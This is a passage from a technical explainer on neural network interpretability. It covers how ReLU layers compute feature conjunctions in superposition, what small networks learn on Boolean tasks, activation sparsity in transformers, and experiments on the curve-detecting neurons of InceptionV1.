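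The other active features disturb each measurement by an amount of order √(k/d). With k = 10 active features and d = 1,000 dimensions, the disturbance is 0.1 for one direction and about 0.14 for the sum of two. A gate with one active feature normally stays 0.5 below the threshold, so it seldom fires by mistake. But with 1,000 features, 9,900 gates have exactly one active feature, and by the error formula of Li and colleagues, an average of between three and four of them would fire wrongly.

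These errors come in bursts because the gates share measurements. If an inactive feature's direction happens to line up with the stored sum, its measurement may be 0.6 instead of 0. Most of the ten gates that pair it with an active feature will then fire together. The average number of errors can therefore be high even if most inputs produce none. The width that a network needs depends on which of these matters, and on whether the threshold stays at 1.5:

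| Requirement | Threshold of 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The average number of errors approaches zero | 16 | 4 |
| The chance of any error approaches zero | 8 | 2 |

These widths are in multiples of k log m and apply when log k is much smaller than log m. The best threshold is above 1.5 because the many inactive features produce more extreme measurements than the few active ones. In a simulation with an enormous number of features, all 4,096 random trials had no errors, but the calculated average number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ because extremely rare trials have so many.

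Li and colleagues also found that combining features before thresholding them can require more width. When m = k⁴, detecting each feature with its own threshold takes a width of 18k log k, after which ANDs can be computed exactly. Adding two measurements and applying one threshold to the total takes a width of 50k log k.

These widths all apply when the active features are selected at random. If the network must be correct for every possible selection, including those whose directions overlap badly, the width grows with k² instead of k.

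### Conjunctions without a dedicated unit

None of the 10,000 shared units is selective for features a and b alone. Yet a unit whose subset contains both, tested with nothing else active, responds 0 to neither feature, 0 to a alone, 0 to b alone and 1 to both, as a strict conjunction would. It would respond the same way to any of the roughly 4,950 pairs in its subset. With three random features active, the unit fires on 2.8% of images, so it is also sparse, but a and b are both present in only about one of every 4,600 firings. Passing the four-condition test for one pair therefore does not show that a unit is dedicated to that pair. The conjunction of a and b is represented by the average of about 100 units, and removing any one of them hardly changes that average.

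Being able to read a conjunction from a layer does not show that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights also makes the AND of every pair of features readable. For a given pair, the reading adds the outputs of units whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. With weights drawn from a standard normal distribution and no other features active, both groups average 0.40 when only one of the two features is active, so the difference is zero. When both are active, the averages are 0.80 and 0.33, a difference of 0.47. Since a layer can have this property without training, finding a readable AND in a trained network is weak evidence that later layers depend on it.

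### What training produces

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it does not guarantee that training will find them, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) tested this by training networks to compute all 4,950 pairs of 100 features, usually with 1,000 units and three active features. Each feature had its own input, and a trained second layer produced the readings.

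The networks did not learn sparse random subsets. Nearly every unit had a substantial weight on every feature, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of features, the units therefore fall into four groups. Newgas calculated their outputs with a bias of 0.05, ignoring the other active features. The last column adds the interaction I from the four-condition test:

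| Weights on a and b | Neither | a alone | b alone | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Positive on a only | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Positive on b only | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Both negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.05 |

Adding the groups with matching signs, subtracting the other two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is exactly the AND of a and b. But an experimenter who tested these units one at a time would find none that detects the AND. Units with two positive weights respond in a graded way, and units with two negative weights fire only when both features are missing.

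The networks used this dense solution even when they had 4,950 units, enough for one per pair. Newgas argues that a reading is more accurate when it averages over all units, provided that few features are active. By his estimate, the dense solution is better when the number of active features grows more slowly than √d/log² m, where d is the number of units. In his main setting that expression is only about 1.5 and three features are active, so the estimate alone does not explain the result. Another likely cause is weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training and so favours many small ones. With ten or more active features, some networks stopped computing ANDs and instead produced about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs.

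Networks trained on a chosen list of pairs can behave differently, and Adler and colleagues found shared codes in some of them, so the task and training conditions affect which solution a network learns. The lower limit on the number of bits applies to all of these networks, because the proof does not depend on how the weights were obtained.

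## What small networks learn when the task is made of combinations

When the task is a known logical formula, an experimenter can compare the trained weights with the combinations the network had to learn. Adler and colleagues did this with networks that had 16 inputs, one layer of 16 ReLU units and a single output. Each formula was an OR of eight ANDs that used every input once, so it was true when both inputs in at least one of the eight pairs were on. In their main example, the pairs include inputs 3 and 11, 0 and 4, and 9 and 13. They trained the network on inputs and correct answers, without giving it the formula, making 2,000 passes through 30,000 random examples. About half of the examples were true, and each had between two and six inputs on.

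### One unit, four pairs

The output of such a network depends on a weighted sum of its hidden units, each with a positive or negative output weight. The first-layer weights look random unless the paired inputs are placed side by side. Among the units with positive output weights, the two inputs in a pair have almost identical weights. Inputs 3 and 11 both have positive weights on units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and inputs 9 and 13 both have them on units 0, 6, 8 and 14. All of these units have clearly negative biases. The network had learned shared codes much like the hand-built ones, though with uneven weights.

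Unit 4 belongs to the codes of four pairs: 3 with 11, 0 with 4, 7 with 15, and 1 with 14. Only these four of the 28 possible pairs of the eight inputs are in the formula. Adler and colleagues point out that the unit responds about as much to inputs 3 and 4, which are not a pair in the formula, as to inputs 3 and 11, which are. Unit 4 is therefore better described as detecting at least two of these eight inputs than as detecting any particular pair. The network can still distinguish the two cases, because inputs 3 and 11 share six units with positive weights and inputs 3 and 4 share only two.

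Lack of space cannot explain this sharing, since the network had 16 units and needed only eight to give each pair its own. Adler and colleagues hypothesize, but have not proved, that there are many more ways to arrange overlapping codes than separate ones, which would make training more likely to end in an overlapping arrangement.

Adler and colleagues recovered the formula from the weights alone. For each input, they ignored the signs of its weights and looked for the other input whose weights correlated most closely with them. They tested this on ten random formulas for each combination of network size and amount of training data. The method found nearly every pair whenever the network had been trained on enough examples to do well on new ones.

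### Units that count against a match

Inputs 3 and 4 still send some positive signal to the output through units 0 and 4, but unit 3 offsets it. Unit 3 has positive weights on both inputs and a negative output weight, so it lowers the output when they are on. Its weights on inputs 3 and 11 have opposite signs and largely cancel.

Adler and colleagues call units with negative output weights "negative witnesses". In this network, their weights on paired inputs usually have opposite signs. A unit with weights of +1 and −1 on a pair and no bias fires when only the first input is on, but not when both are. Together with a unit whose signs are reversed, it computes XOR. So the network identifies a complete pair partly by subtracting evidence that only one input of a pair is on.

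For combinations of four inputs, a common pattern in the negative witnesses was three negative weights and one positive. Adler and colleagues illustrate it with weights of −1, −1, −1 and +2 and a bias of +1. If the fourth input is on, the pre-activation is 3 minus the number of other inputs that are on, so the unit is silent only when all four are on. But if only the fourth input is off, the pre-activation is 1 − 3 = −2 and the unit is also silent. Detecting every incomplete combination therefore takes several such units, with the positive weight on different inputs.

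The number of units that become negative witnesses depends on the training data. When half of the examples were true, about half of the units had negative output weights, but very few did in other runs where 90% of the examples were true.

### Learned biases

A threshold turns a union into a conjunction, so networks trained on ANDs should have more negative biases than networks trained on ORs. Adler and colleagues compared the formula of eight ANDs with a plain OR of all 16 inputs, using ten training runs and looking only at units with positive output weights:

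| Task | Average bias | Largest bias, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| Eight ANDs joined by OR | −0.61 | 1.54 |
| OR of all inputs | 0.008 | 0.031 |

The difference is large and in the predicted direction. But a bias is meaningful only relative to the weights, since doubling both doesn't change which inputs make the unit fire. Adler and colleagues note that the AND biases tend to be a little smaller than the theory predicts, which makes it easier for one input alone to make a unit fire.

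The reverse formula, eight ORs joined by AND, gave a less expected result. Most hidden units again detected conjunctions, but of absent inputs, rather than computing the ORs for the output to combine. These units had negative weights on both inputs of a pair, usually a positive bias, and a negative output weight. Such a unit works like ReLU(1 − A − B), which is active only when both inputs are missing. The formula is false exactly when both inputs of at least one pair are missing, so any one of these units can push the output towards "false". An experimenter who switched on one input at a time and waited for a response would have missed these units.

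Training also produced inhibition by specific inputs. Adler and colleagues used formulas whose combinations require three inputs to be on and a fourth, forbidden input to be off. The units that detected these combinations had positive weights on the three required inputs and a negative weight on the forbidden one. In one network with two such combinations, the output was 0.9999 when only the required inputs were on and 0.0015 when the forbidden input was on too. The forbidden input silenced the units that raised the output and excited the units that lowered it.

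### When errors begin

Adler and colleagues tested how many combinations a layer can hold. They gave networks of 16, 32 and 64 units between 2 and 64 combinations, each made of four inputs from a set of 32. In a typical false example, three of the four inputs in a combination were on, along with one to three other inputs. A network that responded to any three inputs of a combination would have gotten these examples wrong.

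For all three sizes, errors began roughly when the number of combinations reached the number of units. To look for the cause, Adler and colleagues counted, for each combination, the units with positive output weights that also had positive weights on all of that combination's four inputs. The average count was 14 with 4 combinations and 64 units. Errors began when the average fell below a threshold between 1.5 and 2.

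A rough calculation explains the limit. About half of the units have positive output weights, and each of these has positive weights on about half of the 32 inputs, enough for four separate combinations of four inputs. If all its weights were positive, a unit could not distinguish four inputs of one combination from four inputs of different ones. A layer of 32 units therefore has room for about 16 × 4 = 64 combinations, enough to include each of 32 combinations twice.

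By the same calculation, 64 inputs would double the room, so errors would begin at about twice as many combinations as units. The match between the number of combinations and the number of units is therefore partly a result of using 32 inputs. The calculation also ignores combinations that share inputs, which matters more as their number grows. For 32 units and 64 combinations, the calculation allows one place per combination, no more than randomly chosen signs would give.

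Networks with several outputs reached a similar limit. With 32 units and eight combinations per output, a network with two outputs got both right on 97.3% of new examples, and one with three outputs got all three right on 95.05%. With four outputs, for a total of 32 combinations, the error rate rose to around a third. These networks handled far fewer combinations than the hand-built codes allow in theory, although Adler and colleagues mention that networks trained on pairs can handle many more combinations than networks trained on groups of four.

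As the number of combinations rose beyond about 15 to 20, a growing share of the units with positive output weights had positive biases, whatever the size of the layer. Patterns of three positive weights and one negative also became more common, and Adler and colleagues think the negative weight was serving the function of a negative bias. A negative bias is therefore a common sign of a conjunction detector but not a requirement.

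### The order in which the patterns appear

Adler and colleagues followed a network of 32 units through 20 passes over the training data for a formula with four combinations. The signs of the weights were random at the start, so the most common pattern was two positive and two negative weights on a combination. The number of units with four positive weights on a combination and a positive output weight rose sharply during the first pass and stopped growing after the second.

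The error was still around 55% at that point. Guessing would give an error of only 50% on a balanced set of true and false examples, so this figure is probably the training loss, not the share of wrong answers. The error disappeared only later, as negative witnesses with three negative weights and one positive replaced many of those with two of each. In this task, the network learned to detect positive evidence first, but it did not become accurate until it could recognise near misses.

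*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) contains a proof in which training also builds conjunctions from simpler units. The first stage of training turns some randomly initialized units into counters, whose output depends mainly on how many conditions in a set are met. Counters are graded templates on their own, and the proof uses them to approximate conjunctions. Units with suitable starting values are rare, so the layer must be wide enough to contain some by chance. The proof is therefore a poor guide to layers of 16 to 64 units.

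### Finding four ones in a row

One of the tasks resembles one-dimensional vision. The input is a row of 128 positions, each 0 or 1, and the network must decide whether four neighbouring positions are all 1. Every example has six ones within a stretch of eight positions. Adler and colleagues trained a layer of 128 units on 10,000 examples for 20 passes, and it then classified 99% of new examples correctly.

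There are 125 places where a run of four can start, so the correct output is the OR of 125 ANDs. The network was not given this rule, and because it was not convolutional, it had to learn each position separately. In the units with positive output weights, runs of four positive input weights alternate with stretches of negative weights. On average, 12.8 of these units have positive weights on all four positions of a given run, and two different runs share 2.35 of them. All of these units have negative biases, although the biases started at random values between −1 and 1.

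Only 70 units detect the runs, so each unit covers about 23 of the 125. Sharing units does little harm here, because the ones in any example lie close together and two distant runs never occur at once. A unit that responds to either a run near the left end or another near the right computes a union of conjunctions, which is enough because the network only has to report *whether* there is a run.

To test whether they had read the weights correctly, Adler and colleagues wrote a small decoding program. It lists the units that cover each run, and then reports a run as present if all of them exceed a cutoff calculated from their weights and biases. They tested it on 50 trained networks with 2,000 new examples each:

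| | Misses among true examples | False alarms among false examples |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Decoding program | 7.66% | 6.82% |

The program also identified exactly the right set of runs in 82.6% of examples, which the network was never trained to do. Many of its mistakes were near misses, such as reporting one run when five ones in a row count as two. It is less accurate than the network, but it does not use the negative witnesses. This is good evidence that the codes are central to the computation, in a task simple enough for a researcher to know what to look for.

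A network can be accurate on new examples without having found the underlying rule. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) points to growing evidence that trained networks can fit their data or use statistical shortcuts without recovering the rule. To avoid this, it restricts training to networks that exactly compute combinations of AND, OR and XOR, instead of interpreting an ordinary network afterwards.

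### Why all pairs at once gives a dense layer

The dense layers that Newgas obtained by training on all 4,950 pairs follow the same rule for the signs of their weights as the codes that Adler and colleagues found, although the two seem to have little else in common. Newgas's readout for a pair adds the units whose weights on the two inputs have matching signs and subtracts the others. In the network with eight pairs, the units with positive output weights have matching weights on each pair, and the negative witnesses mostly have opposite ones.

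The difference comes from the number of outputs. In a network with one output, each unit has a single output weight that has to serve all eight pairs. A unit is most useful if its input weights match in every pair or differ in every pair, so training has to organize the first layer around the formula. Newgas's networks had a separate output for every pair. A unit could have a positive output weight for one pair and a negative one for another, so a random arrangement of signs worked.

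An experiment by Newgas supports this explanation. When he fixed the first layer at random values and trained only the readings, they showed a similar pattern. In an earlier post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, he reported that the error was worse only by a constant factor, which fits Hänni and colleagues' result for random layers. The weights no longer fell neatly into two values when Newgas varied the number of active features during training, and he doubts that such a clean pattern would appear outside toy models.

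The same hidden units can also give the XOR of two features instead of the AND, but this requires different and larger readout weights. The readout weights therefore determine which function the network computes, and the hidden layer only supplies a varied enough set of responses.

The losses differ as well. Adler and colleagues scored one true-or-false answer on a balanced set of examples. Newgas scored 4,950 numbers at once, one for each pair of features. With three features active, three pairs are complete (both features active), 291 have one active feature and 4,656 are empty. He weighted these three groups to contribute equally to the expected loss, so an error on one complete pair adds as much to the loss as the same error on 1,552 empty ones. Small errors spread over many empty pairs therefore add little, and averaging over all the units produces errors of that kind. He also applied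 weight decay, which likewise pushes towards a dense layer.

Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time. The most direct way to connect the two results would be to train on a subset of the pairs, which Newgas lists among the things he had not tried.

### What the loss can change

Later work on a related task shows how much the loss matters. A network with 50 ReLU units seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs better than it could by handling 50 and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced the gain to a noisy path that carried the inputs around the layer and mixed them.

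Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed that path. When trained on the usual squared error, the network learned 50 of the 100 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. It learned all 100 about equally well when they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead.

The exponent applied to the error can determine whether it is better to concentrate the error in some outputs or spread it across all of them. Suppose a network can either leave half its outputs wrong by 1 and the rest perfect, or make every output wrong by 0.75. The average squared error is 0.50 for the first option and 0.56 for the second, so neglecting half the outputs is better. The average fourth power is 0.50 for the first and 0.32 for the second, so spreading the error is better. All five exponents above 2 that Ferreira da Silva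 and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, had this effect.

The network trained on the fourth power also used sparse codes. Each input had weights of about 0.34 on five to seven of the 50 units and about −0.02 on the others. Each unit was part of 10 to 12 codes. To check that the codes identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activity that one input produced and placed it on the units of another input's code. The strongest output was then always the one for the second input.

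They call the resemblance to the sparse codes of Hänni and colleagues suggestive, not exact, because their own task contains no ANDs. The result shows that changing only the loss can move the same small network from one kind of solution to another, but it doesn't follow that the fourth power would make Newgas's networks sparse.

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, found sparse codes on another task. The network receives a mixture of several items from a large vocabulary and must give each of them the same probability and all other items zero. Training assigned each item a small set of hidden units. A unit appears to turn on when at least one of the items present uses it, which makes it a union. An item scores highest only when all the units in its set are on, which is a conjunction. A Bloom filter, a data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set, works the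 same way. It never misses an item that is present, but it sometimes accepts an absent one because other items have turned on all of its units. Gibson's network also made this kind of error. His account of the weights does not explain why the probabilities are so nearly equal.

### Sparse firing without a penalty

In all these tasks, few inputs are on at a time because the experimenter arranged it. Large networks trained on ordinary text and images also develop layers in which few units fire, even when nothing in the training rewards sparsity. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) measured how many units fire in the ReLU layers of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 units in each of these layers, about half the units fired for a given input before training, as expected with random weights. After training,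 an average of 2.7% fired, or about 83 units, with individual layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%. In ViT-B/16, an image classifier, the average was 6.3%.

Li and colleagues counted how often each unit in the first layer of T5 fired over 409,600 inputs, because an average of 2.7% could also arise if a few units fired all the time and the rest never did. A few units fired about half of the time, 93.5% fired less than 10% of the time, and every unit fired at least occasionally. These layers are therefore sparse in both senses, with few units firing on any one input and most units firing on few inputs.

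Larger networks were sparser. In a 32-layer T5, many of the middle layers had fewer than 1% of their units active. Wider layers had more active units, but these made up a smaller percentage of the layer.

A low firing rate in a trained network is weak evidence that a unit detects a meaningful combination, because sparse firing does not require natural images or meaningful labels. Li and colleagues tested explanations for the sparsity by removing structure from the training data. When all the labels were random, the early layers became sparser and the later ones denser, but every layer still had fewer than 10% of its units active. The network also fired sparsely when they replaced the images with random pixels, and when they kept generating new random images and labels so that it never saw the same pair twice.

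Li and colleagues suspect that the training process is the cause. They show that the first training steps push activations down in a simplified network. They speculate that the same happens in full-sized networks, but this early push would not by itself explain the differences between layers at the end of training.

The units in their formula have no bias, so a negative bias cannot keep them silent. Weights can have the same effect if the inputs have something in common. For instance, if one input is always 1, a weight of −2 on it is equivalent to a bias of −2.

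### Units that never quite switch off

Counting active units is easy with ReLU because its output is exactly zero for any negative pre-activation. Many recent language models use smoother functions such as SiLU, which multiplies the pre-activation z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). SiLU gives 0.73 for z = 1, −0.27 for z = −1 and −0.03 for z = −5. Its output is almost never exactly zero, so the measured sparsity depends on the cutoff the experimenter chooses for treating a value as zero.

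*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these models develop effective sparsity without any penalty or special design. It also notes that most research has looked at particular forms of sparsity, and that there was still no systematic account for modern models.

The choice of activation function seems to have little effect on network performance. When Li and colleagues replaced the smooth function GELU with ReLU in their image classifier, accuracy fell from 47.78% to 47.58%. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) compared ReLU with SiLU in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The final loss was about the same, and SiLU did slightly better on a set of tasks. The especially sparse models in that paper are sparse because of a penalty added during training, so they do not show what ordinary training produces.

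Modern models usually combine these functions with a gate. A gated unit computes two weighted sums, passes one of them through SiLU and multiplies the results. Suppose each sum tracks a different binary feature, and is 1 when that feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The unit then outputs 0.73 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Either feature alone is multiplied by zero, so the unit detects a strict conjunction without any threshold.

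## How the curve neurons of InceptionV1 respond to images

When a network learns a logical formula, the experimenter knows in advance which combinations to look for. InceptionV1 instead learned to sort photographs into categories, none of which was "curve". Its layer mixed3b nevertheless contains ten units that fire for curved lines and boundaries, each at a different orientation. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and five co-authors, the same six people as Olah and colleagues, published a study of how these units respond.

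Researchers disagree about whether units detect features a person could name, and curves made a good test case. Most researchers accept that early layers detect edges, but many doubt reports of units that detect ears or faces. Curves fall between edges and these more disputed features. They are also easy to draw to specification, and the units that detect them are only a few layers from the pixels.

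Cammarata and colleagues split the statement "this unit detects curves" into four claims. Causality means that curves themselves make the unit fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves in photographs. Generality means the unit responds to many sorts of curve, whatever their radius, colour, brightness or texture. Purity means the unit has no important second function. The fourth claim is that the units in the family together cover every orientation. All four could be true of a unit that fires for half a curve, so they leave open whether the unit detects a combination.

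Some experiments took a lot of manual labour, so the most detailed results concern a single unit, number 379 in mixed3b (3b:379). Cammarata and colleagues expected the same ideas to apply to the rest of the curve neuron family.

### Mostly silent, occasionally very active

The pre-activation of 3b:379 averages about −200 across the dataset and is above zero in only 11% of cases. The average includes the bias and the inhibition from other units, so it does not show how much of the neuron's inactivity is due to the threshold alone.

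Clear curves at one particular orientation are rare in photographs, so a unit that fires 11% of the time must often be responding to something less than a clear curve. Consistent with this, most of its firings are weak. Its activations above zero follow a roughly exponential distribution, in which 37% of values exceed the average, 5% exceed three times the average and 0.7% exceed five times the average.

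To see what the different levels correspond to, Cammarata and colleagues sampled images at random from each part of the range:

| Pre-activation of 3b:379 | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves much like the image optimized for the unit |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly off-orientation |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, some curves about 45° off |
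| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° from the unit's best orientation |

The images that inhibit the unit most are thus also curves, but at the wrong orientation, whereas a blank wall merely fails to excite it. This inhibition by rival features makes the unit more selective for orientation than a threshold alone would. An image with a straight line tends to produce a pre-activation near zero, which is about 200 above the average, so it brings the unit closer to firing than a typical image does, even if the unit stays silent.

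### Curves or clocks?

Many of the images that excite 3b:379 most strongly are photographs of clocks. The unit might respond to the curved rim, or to the numerals, the hands or something else clocks have in common. The activation is a single number for the whole patch, so we can't tell from it which of these the unit responds to.

Cammarata and colleagues therefore traced the activation back by one layer. They multiplied the output of every unit in the previous layer, mixed3a, by its weight on 3b:379 to find how much each unit added or subtracted at each position. They then generated an image to excite the same mixed3a units in the same proportions. The generated images showed curves, even for many photographs where a person would first notice something else. The sum of these amounts is not quite exact, because the combined weights leave out the ReLU between the two layers.

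Optimized images provide separate evidence that curves cause the curve units to fire, because the program that makes them starts without a photograph and so cannot copy curved objects such as clocks. Every optimized image for these units contained curves, even when the program was rewarded for producing images that differed from one another. This is evidence against a second stimulus that excites the units equally strongly, though the method has limits. It does not rule out a second stimulus that excites them weakly, so experiments with ordinary photographs and drawings are also needed.

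### Eight hundred labels

Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly 3b:379 responded to them. Strong activations are very rare, so to represent them well he had drawn the same number of images from each 100-wide bin of the unit's activation range. He labelled an image "curve" if a curve near the unit's best orientation crossed most of the image's width, or "imperfect curve" if that curve had a clear defect. Images with a curve more than 45° off were "opposing", and those without any curve were "unrelated". The labels separated cleanly by activation, with curves at the top of the range and opposing curves at the bottom.

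This shows that a strong activation is good evidence of a curve. It is harder to establish whether a curve reliably produces an activation, because strong activations are much rarer than silence. Suppose that 3b:379 fires strongly on 1,000 patches, all of them curves, and is silent on 890,000 patches that contain none. A labeller who wrongly sees a curve in 1% of the silent patches will report 8,900 missed curves. The unit will then seem to detect only about 10% of all curves, even though it detected every one. Cammarata and colleagues found that most images labelled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all, after correcting for how common each activation level is. They attributed this at least partly to labelling errors, so they did not publish a precision-recall curve, the usual summary of false alarms and misses.

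Weighting each activation level of neuron 3b:379 by its size as well as its frequency gives an estimate of how much that level contributes to the neuron's average output. Size matters because later layers receive the output itself, so a strong activation affects them more than a weak one. In an exponential distribution, for example, the 5% of activations above three times the average contribute 20% of the total output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

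Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. When they traced the activations for some of the "unrelated" images, they found faint curves that Cammarata had overlooked. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had also begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there. They suggest that the unit detects curves better than a person does in such cases.

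That may be true, but this check is weaker than the blind labelling. It covers only images that have already made the unit fire. The traced image will also tend to look curved, because it is built from the inputs of a curve unit, many of which detect lines and smaller curves. Several fresh labellers would have provided a better check than one tired author. Until that is done, the labels support only 55% of the unit's output, and the rest is unexplained.

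### Turning the photographs

If the ten units detect the same feature at different orientations, rotating an image should weaken one unit's response and strengthen the next one's. Cammarata and colleagues took photographs that excited a curve unit, rotated them and recorded the responses of all ten units. Each unit's response formed a bell-shaped bump around its best orientation, and as one unit stopped responding, the unit with the next orientation started.

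Rotating the image also helps test whether a curve unit is detecting clocks. A unit that detected clocks in general would keep firing when a clock was turned by 90°. A unit that detected only upright clocks might stop, but then it would be odd for the next curve unit to start firing at just that point.

However, rotating a photograph changes only the orientation of its curves, and photographs are not labelled with measurements of their curves. The experimenters therefore had to draw curves to vary their other properties.

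### Drawn curves

Neuroscientists have long used simple drawings to test cells in the visual system, and Cammarata and colleagues modelled their experiments on searches for curve cells in the brain. They rendered arcs at many orientations and curvatures, and measured each unit's response to every combination. The best arcs drove units up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on the dataset, and resembled the images optimized for the same units. Olah and colleagues report that the mixed3b units respond best to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels.

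The figure of 24 standard deviations shows that a bare drawing can excite the unit far more than a typical photograph does, but it cannot be used to compare units that fire at different rates. A unit that rarely fires will score high on this scale whenever it does. For example, a unit that outputs 10 on one image in 1,000 and zero on the others has a standard deviation of 0.32, so each of its firings is nearly 32 standard deviations above its average.

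The map of responses is triangular. Tightly curved arcs excite the unit over a wider range of orientations than nearly flat ones do, because a tighter arc of the same length turns through more directions. A full circle contains curves of every orientation, so it should contain the one that each unit detects.

Changing the colour of the arc or filling in the shape made little difference, which supports the view that the units respond to curves in general. The particular colours seem to matter little, but Olah and colleagues report that the units respond more strongly when the two sides of the curve differ in colour, and the optimized images often have opposite hues on either side.

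The drawings also showed that, in thin streaks of the response maps, a barely visible change in orientation or curvature shifts a neuron's response by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues call the neurons fragile, and saw the same problem in edge detectors as early as conv2d1. They varied only the orientation and curvature of a simple drawing, and expected that changes to individual pixels could disrupt the responses more. The neurons therefore respond to broad classes of curve, but may respond differently to two curves that look the same.

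### Two straight lines instead of a curve

The units also respond partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. A straight edge can be thought of as a curve with an infinite radius, but the units might instead detect anything with the right slant. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues drew angles, each made of two straight lines meeting at a corner.

In the map of responses to angles, the active region formed two lines. On each line, one arm of the angle lay along the tangent of the unit's curve and the other arm did not fit. The strongest response came where the lines touched, at the angle that most resembles the unit's curve. Rounding the corner in stages increased the peak response at every stage and filled in the space between the lines, until the map looked like the one for arcs.

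3b:379 responds somewhat when either arm fits alone, and more when both fit. A strict conjunction detector would not respond to one arm alone, so 3b:379 is not one. It may still be a conjunction detector in the looser sense if the partial responses are small enough. The map shows those responses as shades of colour, not as a share of the peak, but Olah and colleagues report that curve units do not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.

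A simple model has the same pattern. Suppose that a unit reads eight short pieces along a curve, each with a weight of 1, and has a bias of −2:

| Stimulus | Pieces that fit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| One arm of an angle fits | 3 | 1 |
| Both arms fit | 6 | 4 |
| Curve with one piece missing | 7 | 5 |
| Complete curve | 8 | 6 |

One arm supplies half as many pieces as two but produces only a quarter of the output, because the threshold subtracts the same amount in both cases. The interaction I is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = +2, which here shows only that the unit has a threshold. Any three pieces make the unit fire, so no particular piece is necessary. The unit is a graded template with a threshold. This also seems the best description of the curve units, which need a good part of the curve and respond more strongly to more of it.

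The angle experiment does not firmly establish this, for two reasons. First, when only one arm fits the curve, the other may inhibit the unit, so the partial responses might be larger if each line appeared alone. Second, when both arms fit, they also form a corner near the middle of the curve. That corner resembles a short, tight curve, so part of the extra response could come from it rather than from the combination of the arms. Erasing one section of a drawn arc at a time would test more directly which parts the unit needs.

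### Lines that no curve needs

Images optimized for the curve units contain a curve with short lines sticking out from it at right angles, inwards and outwards, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues call this "combing" and find it in curve units from many networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

Combing, in which lines perpendicular to a curve excite the curve detector, has several possible explanations. Many curves in the modern world have lines across them, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. The units may also help to detect fur. Perpendicular lines may make a curve stand out by contrasting with it more than a plain background does. Combing may also be a side effect of how the network builds the units. A curve detector has to reject textures made of many parallel lines. Perpendicular lines inhibit edge detectors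 in conv2d1, so excitation from such lines could be an indirect way to keep parallel edges from counting as a curve.

The teeth raise the units' output but aren't necessary, since the units also fire strongly for plain drawn arcs. Whether combing counts against purity depends on its cause. If it helps later layers detect fur, it is a second function, closely related to detecting curves.

### Other orientations, other layers

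Cammarata and colleagues compared whole families of units using radial tuning plots. The angle on the plot is the orientation of a drawn curve, and the distance from the centre is the unit's response to it. A unit that detects one orientation appears as a single petal. The petals of the ten curve units in mixed3b are clean but leave two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. Other units in the layer, which respond to curves at two different orientations, help fill these gaps.

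The claim about the family is therefore true only if neurons outside it also contribute. Later measurements with the same kind of drawn curves agree. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) also finds that the original neurons cover the circle of orientations coarsely and leave gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found detectors for several of the missing orientations by looking at combinations of units.

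InceptionV1 has curve units in four successive layers, and their responses change from one to the next:

| Layer | Response to drawn curves |
|---|---|
| conv2d2 | One range of orientations, with a weak "echo" 180° away |
| mixed3a | Similar to mixed3b, but still with echoes |
| mixed3b | One range of orientations, without echoes |
| mixed4a | Often curves that belong to particular objects or three-dimensional shapes |

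An echo is a response to the opposite curve, as when a unit that responds to a hill also responds to a valley. The two curves have parallel tangents at their midpoints, so a unit that detected only the slant of the line would respond to both. By mixed3b the units no longer respond to both, which is better evidence that they detect curves than any response to an isolated arc.

In mixed4a, deciding what a unit detects becomes a matter of judgement. On the radial plot, unit 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, and Cammarata and colleagues concluded that it detects tilted circles. If it had been tested only with flat arcs, it would have looked like an impure curve detector.

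### Curve units in other networks

Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which makes it less likely that those in InceptionV1 are an accident of its design or training. They saw a few of the same low-level features in InceptionV3, in networks trained on the Places365 collection and in plain convolutional networks that they trained from scratch.

They called this evidence anecdotal because they had not studied the other networks with the same care. An optimized image that looks like a curve is much weaker evidence than the full set of measurements on 3b:379. High correlation between units in two networks would not show that the units detect the same feature either. As Olah and colleagues point out, a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies would be highly correlated despite important differences. All the networks they named are also convolutional.

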